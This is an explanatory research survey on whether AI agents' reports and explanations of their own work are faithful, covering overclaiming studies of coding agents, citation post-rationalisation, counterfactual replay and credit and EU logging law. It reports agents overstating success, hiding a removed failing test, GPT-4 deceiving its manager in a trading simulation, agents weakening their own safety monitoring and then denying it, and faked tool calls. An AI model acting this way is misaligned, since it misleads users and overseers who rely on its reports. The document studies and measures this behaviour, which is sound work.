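OverclaimBench measures one kind of claim in scenarios that researchers designed. Evidence from ordinary work comes largely from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined these sessions with another collection, for a total of 20,574. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the problems they identified between developers and agents.

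Yang and colleagues started from cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

- **Overstated success (69.3%).** One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still asked for 100.
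- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** An agent stated that one audio component was causing silence, although its tests had not isolated that component.
- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** An agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", citing a health check that concerned the previous version.

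Most of these agents had done real work, with tests that passed or changes that went through, but they claimed more in their reports than those results established. A reviewer who checked only that the tests had passed would have missed this.

The percentages cover only mistakes that users noticed. Users are probably more likely to notice that a program still fails than that an agent misnamed a source, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the noticed ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this selection in a separate sample of 435 reports by checking every report, whether or not anyone had complained. Of the 162 reports with at least one false or unsupported claim, 100 had two or more.

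*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions, many of them also from SWE-chat. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including a wrong total that did no harm. Developers can expect frequent small inaccuracies and occasional serious ones.

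After a user challenged an agent's claim, dealing with the challenge took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. False reports don't account for all of this time and dissatisfaction. In many cases the agent would have had to finish or repair the work even if it had reported honestly, and users may have been annoyed that the software was broken.

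Yang and colleagues also built a detector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log up to that point. They tested it on 2,356 hand-labelled claims. It flagged 86.98% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it flagged only 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. The detector's instructions drew on the four categories, which probably helped, although the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

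Even with a full log, some claims require judgement. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but the detector flagged it. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels and the detector may also share errors, which would make the detector's true accuracy lower than measured.

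### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions. They used 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, and matched the claims in each final report to entries in the log. They defined omission as

1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions).

In the 5,115 sessions that could be scored, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning only about one in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match.

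The one-in-eleven figure mostly shows that reports are short, and leaving out an action does not make a report false. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A report that listed all 59 would be as tedious as the log. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so an agent that read 12 configuration files and wrote "I read all the configuration files" would get credit for reading only one. A report with four claims about 59 actions could therefore score no better than about 7%, however accurate it was.

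An omission misleads when a reader would reasonably assume that the agent did something it didn't do. A report doesn't need to list every search command, but a user who asked for a review of 221 modules needs to know that the agent skipped 85. A count of unmentioned actions can't distinguish these cases, because it gives every action equal weight and leaves out work the agent never did.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed its validation check. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When they judged 99 of these claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56% (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model considered 67% of the 99 claims supported, and the human coder only 36%. The model's overall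 result was that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and they conclude from this only that the real share is probably higher. The hand coding can't be used to estimate the real share either, because the 99 claims were not a simple random sample of all claims. The study is good evidence that reports are incomplete, but it doesn't establish how often they are wrong.

They report one other pattern, that an agent's report resembles its original plan more closely the further the agent departs from the plan. To measure this, they reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as reading and writing. They then compared how much of the report's sequence also appears, in the same order, in the plan and in the log. With LCS as the length of the longest sequence that two records share in order, and |R| as the length of the report,

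drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Drift is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Its correlation with how far the agent departed from the plan was 0.548.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Drift then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. The correlation therefore overstates how much agents change their account of what they did, though the definitions don't explain why so many reports were closer to the plan when the agent had departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that the pattern is not evidence of intent or of false claims about outcomes.

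### Honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

An agent that can't recognise a mistake may falsely report success in good faith. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. When Gupta asked them whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

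This excuse is less plausible in OverclaimBench, because the agent's context contains the evidence against its claim. But agents don't always use the information in their context. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock experiment, agents moved files that their prompts correctly listed as locked. An agent that has opened 175 of 221 files may likewise fail to work out that 46 are left.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the builders had merely been careless, some of them should have understated their work. The numbers are small, but they suggest a bias towards claiming success. Training could produce such a bias without giving the agents any intention to deceive.

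Sometimes an agent's reasoning shows that it had noticed a fact it left out of its report. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent converting a set of tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Moments later, its report to the user marked the conversion as complete and gave the number of tests converted, but didn't mention the removal. The agent may have treated the test as unimportant, since it also wrote that most of the core functionality was intact.

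*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2024) describes the best-known case of an agent giving a false reason. GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, received an insider tip and traded on it, although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager and gave another. A log of trades would have confirmed the purchase but not exposed the false reason. The manager would have needed to see the tip and the agent's private reasoning to suspect it.

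The trading scenario put the agent under pressure and gave it something to hide, whereas OverclaimBench did neither. Agents also give false accounts outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

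Researchers could test whether ignorance explains the false claims in a case like OverclaimBench by giving the agent an automatically generated list of the files it hasn't opened, just before it writes its report. If the false claims disappeared, the agent had probably lost track of what it had read. If they persisted, researchers would have to look for another cause, such as a learned preference for reports that sound complete.

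### What a log can and cannot settle

A log is most useful for checking claims that require a particular action. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, the agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but the log contained no command that would create one. A claim-to-evidence graph of the kind LEDGER builds could help a reviewer find such unsupported claims quickly.

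This reasoning assumes that the log is complete. SWE-chat includes subagent transcripts only where the coding agent supports recording them, so a subagent may have taken an action that is missing from the main log. Similarly, if an agent reports changing 39 files and the log shows a few edits and one script, the script may have changed the rest. A claim that the agent did not do something, such as "I did not modify the configuration", is especially hard to confirm, because an unrecorded action could make it false.

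A log of commands may also not show the resulting state. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. Similarly, if a shop's agent reported that a refund had reached the customer, its log would show the request to the payment system, but only the bank's records would show that the money arrived.

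Agents may also tamper with the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of an incident where OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent's report could match such a transcript and still be false.

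Even a complete and accurate log has no separate entry for some of the actions that agents report, such as checking or considering something. The OverclaimBench researchers asked a model to approve a proof that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved it and said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified. The log confirmed that the model had opened the file. But the model's report restated the faulty step in corrected form, and the original step was the only one in the file with no justification. The researchers found the problem by comparing the report with the proof. They suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file.

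## Does grounding an explanation in recorded state make it faithful?

An explanation can cite a recorded fact for every sentence and still be unfaithful, because a fact can justify a decision without having influenced it. For example, the dates and the 30-day limit would justify the day-34 refusal even if the agent had ignored them.

### Correct citations and actual sources

Wallat and colleagues found this gap in systems that cite retrieved documents. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The added phrase was a poor reason to cite that passage. But among the answers that repeated the phrase, the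 model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its prompt.

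Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would cite a passage with nothing added to it. It never cited the relevant but uncited passages, because removing the added words restores the original prompt, and without random sampling the model repeats its original answer. The added words were therefore responsible for all the changed citations, which made up 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 2.9% on a set about web pages. The check mattered more for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. All of these passages were among its citations before the addition, and 79% to 90% were afterward, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations.

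These rates are well below 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the phrase. The test also measures something narrower than whether a model used its sources. The model might have learned about Ledger's role from the article and then chosen its citation by matching words. A citation that moves so easily is poor evidence of where an answer came from, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory.

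Training search agents with rewards for correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

Removing a source tests its influence more directly. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) studied agents that explore a network of linked facts before answering. On 25 questions, a typical agent visited about 12 entries and cited two. When they deleted the cited entries and ran the agent again, 76% of its answers changed and its accuracy fell from 76% to 36%. Deleting the same number of uncited entries at random changed 31% of answers and didn't reduce accuracy. The citations therefore usually included an entry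 that affected the answer.

It is less clear how much the citations left out. When every entry that the agent had visited but not cited was deleted, 32% of its answers changed, about the same as with random deletion, and it lost only two correct answers. When two versions of the agent with stricter citation rules had only their cited entries, their accuracy fell from 80% to 28% and from 72% to 24%. Some of that drop may have come from having to search a network with most of its links missing.

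*ProvenAI* (2026) gives a single example in which the documents a model cited did not match the ones that influenced its output. The model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents that prove it. The researchers then removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations.

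### Judges that check only support

Many automatic tests of "faithfulness" measure support alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train agents to make decisions for a user when other people supply misleading material. A financial adviser might, for example, see a fabricated endorsement of a fund. The agent picks an option and gives reasons with citations, and a language model scores how well the cited evidence supports each reason, from 0 to 100. For n reasons with scores s₁ to sₙ, the faithfulness score is

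F = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / 100n.

Only evidence that the user has authorised counts, so citing the fabricated endorsement would lower the score. The agent's reward also depends on D, which is 1 if it picked the option that the genuine evidence favours and 0 if it did not:

R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F.

Suppose the endorsement happens to recommend the best fund, and the agent picks it because of the endorsement but cites the fund's low fees. Both D and F are 1, so the agent gets the full reward of 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that F assesses each claim separately and doesn't show whether the claims together justify the choice. F also doesn't show whether the claims influenced the choice. Training raised F by up to 49 percentage points, so the agents learned to cite better evidence. The accuracy of their decisions rose by up to 29 points, which is a better sign that manipulation affected them less,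 because it measures what they chose.

In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to reasoning, calling a step unfaithful if the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence don't support it well enough. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that an agent cites from evidence that supports its claim, and label relevant evidence that the answer omits. The refund agent's explanation, "outside the window", would pass any of these checks regardless of what caused the refusal.

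### How a structured explanation can miss the driver

An explanation recorded in typed fields is still self-report if the agent fills in the fields itself. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". The prompts included an answer suggested by a user. To test whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. They counted it as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new samples.

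Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but it also named 23% of those that had made no difference. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 0.50, and no model scored above 0.66. Training four open models on the results of such removals raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. A "relied on" field can therefore become informative, but only after someone has run experiments to find out what the model relied on.

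*TriEx* had poker agents fill in a more detailed record before each move, with labels for their reasons and pointers to the evidence, such as their profile of an opponent. A rule-based program and a language model then compared the record with the state of the game. Before the first shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with both the action and the game. Afterwards, a much larger share contained contradictions, implausible justifications or omissions, which the researchers classed as rationalisation. The share was similar in all three later stages, so explanations seem to have got worse once the game became more complex and then levelled off.

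The auditors also became less reliable at those later stages, so some of the apparent rationalisation may be their error. Because the audit mostly checks consistency, an agent that raised on a whim and then recorded the correct odds could pass. *TriEx* provides better evidence of influence from an experiment that edited the profiles agents kept of their opponents. Making an opponent look more or less aggressive, or more or less tolerant of risk, changed the agent's action in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore affected the agents' play, even though the agents had written them.

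Accurate state can also be available to an agent without affecting what it does. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents could read from a table which files were locked, but still tried to move them. Nor does a fact's apparent usefulness show how much it influenced the agent. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, a document's usefulness when judged alone did not predict how much it contributed to the rest of the search.

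Sometimes a second model infers the links between the recorded facts and the decision, as in LEDGER's claim-to-evidence graphs. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) gave three models the recorded beliefs and actions of an agent managing a power grid. The prompt presumed each action was right, and the models justified 80% to 95% of the agent's mistaken actions.

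Canale and Soulis (2026) tested such inferences in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs from agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the tasks included issuing refunds and handling product recalls. Thirteen frontier models read each run and proposed a replacement action for one step. The researchers restored the shop's state just before that step, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations from the original action, and subtracted their success rate from the rate with the change. The highest-scoring model's proposals raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points, while five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair doesn't prove that the model found the original mistake, because an agent can sometimes recover from an early mistake through a later correction.

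Finally, an explanation based on a record can't identify an influence that the record omits. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), presenting the same words as a list instead of prose changed how often agents cited a passage by an estimated 6.7 percentage points. A record that stored the facts but not the layout would miss this influence. Comparing repeated runs doesn't expose such gaps because records that all omit the same thing still match, as *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out. Recording software can also add false entries. In the finance experiments in Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software entered a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the agent's text. The logs didn't mark which decisions were defaults, so a reviewer might try to explain a choice that the agent never made.

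### Replaying the refusal

To find out whether a fact influenced a decision, somebody has to change it and run the decision again, as Freedman and Toni did when they removed attributes from pairs of drugs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes the procedure for one step of an agent's work. Keep everything before the decision fixed, edit the context c to make an altered version c′, and sample the agent's action N times from each:

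a₁, …, a_N from π(a | c) and a′₁, …, a′_N from π(a | c′).

The shop could do this with the day-34 refusal. It would use the record to restore the agent's context from before it began reasoning about the request, then run three versions 20 times each. The counts below are invented.

| Version | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded: day 34, with the note | 19 |
| Without the note: still day 34 | 7 |
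| Request moved to day 20: note still present | 17 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of refusals in two versions with n runs each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For the note, the difference is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and the square root is about 0.117, so the interval is 0.60 ± 0.23, or 37 to 83 percentage points. For the date, the difference is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 and the square root is about 0.094, so the interval is 0.10 ± 0.18, or −8 to 28 points. The formula is rough for samples this small. Newcombe's method suits them better and gives intervals of 31 to 77 and −11 to 31 points, which lead to the same conclusions.

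The note was therefore the main cause. Moving the date may have had no effect, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one. The two altered versions also differ clearly from each other, by 50 points (24 to 76).

"Outside the window" was true and a sufficient reason under the shop's policy, but it was not a faithful explanation. The replays also show two faults that checking the dates could not have revealed. Without a note on file, the agent would have paid most refunds requested on day 34, against the policy. With a note, it would have refused most customers who asked on day 20, when they were entitled to a refund. The shop could now record in the empty replay field that the agent refused mainly because of the note, and that the policy required a refusal anyway.

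Runs of the altered record have to be compared with fresh runs of the unaltered record, not just with the one refusal that happened. If the shop had replayed the case once without the note, it would have had a 35% chance of seeing another refusal and wrongly concluding that the note made no difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore first resamples a decision without changing anything, to measure how much it varies by chance. Canale and Soulis's continuations from the original action serve the same purpose.

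A handful of replays can miss a large effect. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), many comparisons with as few as three replays per action had no successes on either side, so they could rule out only effects larger than 63 percentage points. An outcome with a 63% chance of occurring in each replay will be absent from all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The shop also has to choose where to restart. If it left the agent's original reasoning in the context, the agent would probably follow that reasoning and refuse again, as the file-lock experiment suggests. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the point that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does later. The note might, for example, have discouraged the agent from looking up an exception for customers in hospital. To measure the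 total effect, the shop should restart from the point where the note entered the context and let the agent redo everything after it.

### Noise, interactions and unnatural inputs

Replays are noisy because agents often decide differently on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues quote a figure from Khatchadourian's study, that frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable. The current version of the study drops one of the three original tasks, which had inconsistent totals and labels. On the remaining two tasks, Gemini and Claude models from 2025 reached the same decision in all three runs on 64% to 94% of cases.

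This measure understates how consistent agents are from one run to the next. If an agent picks one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of cases, and eight runs in only 43%. Replay is still useful when repeatability is low, but a shop needs more runs. With 80 runs of each version instead of 20, and the same shares of refusals, the interval for the date would shrink to about 1 to 19 points.

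An agent can also make the same decision but act differently. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs but called a tool to alert a person in only one. A shop that compared only refusals and payments would miss this kind of difference.

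Even with many runs, a replay measures the agent's tendency and can't establish for certain what would have happened on the original occasion. Suppose the invented shares are exact, and imagine 100 runs whose random choices are fixed in advance. The agent refuses in 95 of them with the note and in 35 without it. Removing the note must therefore turn at least 60 of the 95 refusals into payments, and at most 65, since only 65 runs without the note end in payment. The chance that the note made the difference to the recorded refusal is between 60/95 and 65/95, or 63% to 68%. To get a more definite answer, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes saving the random draws behind the original output and reusing them with the edited prompt. The shop would need control over the model's sampling to do this.

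Changing one factor at a time can also mislead, because factors can interact. Suppose the shop ran a fourth version, with no note and the request on day 20, and the agent never refused. Moving the date would then reduce refusals by 35 points without a note (from 7 in 20 to none), but by 10 points with one. The date would matter after all, mostly for customers without a note.

*Causal Agent Replay* divides the credit between interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be removed. In the refund example, the date gets (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5 points. The note's effect is 60 points on day 34 and 85 on day 20, so it gets 72.5. Together they account for the full 95-point difference between 19 refusals and none. If the date and the note would each have guaranteed a refusal on their own, the method gives each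 half the credit. The number of versions to test doubles with each added item and reaches 1,024 for ten items, so *Causal Agent Replay* estimates the values from a random sample.

An edit can have effects of its own if it makes the input unnatural. Moving the request to day 20 while the customer's message still says the parcel came "over a month ago" would create a contradiction, and the agent might react to that instead of the date. Deleting the note also shortens the context and may leave an empty field. The shop could instead replace the note with a neutral one of similar length, and the *CITECHOICE* result suggests it should also keep the layout the same. If several neutral notes gave similar results, the shop could be more confident that the accusation of abuse was responsible.

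Khatchadourian points out that replaying an agent against live data that has since changed is a different test from replaying it against the original data. Saved tool responses solve this problem only while the agent repeats its original calls. If the agent looks up something new after an edit, the log won't contain a response, so the shop would need a working copy of its database as it was on the day of the original run, and would have to reset that copy after each replay.

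### Systems that test an explanation before giving it

Replays test only the factors that somebody thinks to change. Two recent systems have a language model choose the tests and use the results to write the explanation. Both explain agents that are not themselves language models.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, which explains the choices of neural networks trained to play Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model first drafts an explanation, using standard tools that estimate which features of the game mattered. It then splits the draft into separate claims, notes the evidence for each and plans tests for the doubtful ones. Suppose one claim is that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the network again. If the network still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts the claim as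 refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the move changes as predicted, FAX keeps the claim. It leaves out claims that it couldn't test, or marks them as uncertain.

The researchers trained three players with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights, so that general knowledge of the game wouldn't be enough to explain them. They then asked a language model to use each explanation to predict the player's moves in new situations. Its accuracy was 0.46 with FAX's explanations, 0.20 with the best alternative's, and 0.17 with those from FAX without its testing stage. Fluency scores were 0.97 with testing and 0.99 without it, so a reader could not have identified the better explanations by their fluency. Even with FAX's explanations, more than half the predictions were wrong. A single edit can also make a true claim appear false if the player had another sufficient reason for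 the same move.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator before answering a user's question. The model can add or remove a vehicle, change how one drives, or look up what one was doing at a given time. In the paper's example, a user asks why a car changed lanes. When the model removes a second car from the simulation, the first stays in its lane. The model also makes the first car stay in its lane with the second present, and the journey becomes less safe and less efficient. Its explanation is that the first car changed lanes because the second had blocked its path.

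The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, with another language model as the judge. AXIS raised the judged correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for every model. For four of the five, it also made the judge 23% more accurate at predicting where a car was heading, but it did not consistently help the judge predict the car's next actions.

AXIS's results depend on how closely its simulator matches the real drivers, and here the simulated cars followed known planning programs. The model can also draw a causal conclusion without testing it. In the same example, it concluded that a third car had no influence after querying only what that car was doing, without removing the car to see whether anything changed.

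A shop could apply either method to its refund agent by having a second model propose edits to the record, then replaying the decision with each edit. Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, the shop would need to replay each edit many times. It would also have to check the explanation against the replay counts, since the model that writes it could overstate the results.

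## Is a cause or a justification wanted?

After the replays in the invented refund case, the shop knew that the agent had refused mainly because of the staff note and that the policy required a refusal anyway. The note was the main cause of the decision, and the policy was its justification. Whether an explanation should give the cause or the justification depends on what the reader will use it for.

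### One refusal, three readers

A developer who has to repair the agent needs the cause. If she relied on the explanation "outside the window", she would check the part of the system that handles dates and find nothing wrong. The replay counts would lead her to the note. They would also show that the obvious repair, keeping staff notes out of the agent's context, would make the agent pay most late requests unless she also enforced the 30-day rule.

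Developers can't rely on reading logs alone to find a cause. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The best method on it identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

An auditor mostly needs to know whether the facts supported the decision and whether somebody had authorised the agent to make it. In the refund case, the two dates and the policy answer the first question, and the auditor could approve the refusal without hearing about the note. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe the records needed to answer the second. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later find it unsuitable for her income. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running,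 with which prompt and settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. These records wouldn't show why the model recommended that mortgage, but they might show that somebody had changed the prompt without approval, which the bank would want to know even if something else caused the recommendation.

Some audit questions are causal, however. In another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often after doctors had used an assistant to draft their notes. The safety team has to find out whether the assistant contributed. A list of versions and approvals can't settle that, but it would help the team check whether the delays began after a particular change. Similarly, an auditor who examined the shop's late refusals one at a time would find each one justified, and would miss that the agent usually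 paid equally late customers who had no note on file.

The customer needs a reason she can contest, and a date works because she can check it. But if the shop corrected the date and let the same agent decide again, the agent would probably still refuse because of the note, and she would not get her money. To contest the refusal effectively, she also needs to know about the note, which might be mistaken or concern somebody else.

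The cause alone wouldn't be enough for her either. If the shop told her only that the agent had refused because of a note, she might spend weeks getting the note removed, then learn that a request on day 34 was never eligible.

### Refusing credit in the United States

When a US lender refuses credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to the principal reasons. A justification isn't enough, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because she might find it odd.

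One provision rules out giving a reason that is true but didn't cause the decision. Suppose an application lacks some information but contains enough for a decision, and the lender refuses it because of the applicant's debts. The lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

The CFPB also describes ways to identify the principal reasons when a lender scores applications by points. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If sᵢ is the applicant's score on factor i, and mᵢ is the average score of those people on the same factor, the gap is

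gᵢ = mᵢ − sᵢ,

and the factors with the largest gaps are the principal reasons. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Income | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 20 |

When the scores are added together, as here, the gaps can be added too, and their total is roughly the number of points by which the applicant fell short. Length of residence is the principal reason. It was also a driver of the refusal, because an average score on that factor would have given her 205 points, enough to pass. An average score for payment history would have given her only 185.

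A language model that reads the whole application doesn't award points, so a lender can't do this subtraction, though it could estimate the effect of each factor by replay. The CFPB accepts other methods for scoring systems if their results are substantially similar, but its commentary doesn't discuss replays. For decisions without a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An agent fits neither description neatly. The word "reviewed" would also be too easy to satisfy, since an agent in some sense reviews everything in its context. The lender has to find out which facts mattered because it must give the principal reasons.

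Some lenders might use a scoring program and then an agent. If an applicant passes the program but the agent refuses her, the commentary's rule for combined systems implies that the reasons must come from the agent's assessment. The lender couldn't offer the program's scores as the explanation, even though they would be well documented.

The duty has other limits. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short, and it need not explain how or why the factor counted. The applicant therefore learns what to dispute, but not how much would have to change. The notice must still be specific, and America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a reference to the lender's "internal standards or policies" is insufficient. An agent that wrote "this application does not meet our lending policy" would fail this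 requirement even if the sentence were true.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) applied the duty to lenders that use AI and pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample forms. The duty doesn't depend on that circular, because the commentary itself requires accuracy. Regulation B changed again on 21 July 2026, but according to Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026), the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

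US bank supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, which covers how a bank should validate and monitor its models. New guidance replaced the long-standing version in April 2026, and Ren and colleagues report that it excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank therefore can't use the guidance to decide what its agents' records should contain, but it still has to give accurate reasons when an agent refuses a loan.

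### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats logging and explaining as separate duties. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing whether somebody should get credit. Deciding on an ordinary shop refund is probably not one of those purposes.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Its most detailed requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. They don't have to record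 why the system judged two faces to be the same.

Article 19 requires providers of such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Someone who complains about a decision after seven months might find that the log no longer exists.

Neither article requires a cause or a justification, so a provider could comply with a log that contained neither. A log with the inputs, model version and settings would still let someone look for the cause later.

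These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's text (2026) moves them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

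*Article 86*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, sets out the duty to explain. A person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of almost any system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

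A justification alone would not satisfy the first part, because the system's role is a fact about how the organisation reached the decision. For example, a bank would omit that role if it cited the applicant's debts but did not mention that an agent had recommended refusal and an employee had accepted the recommendation.

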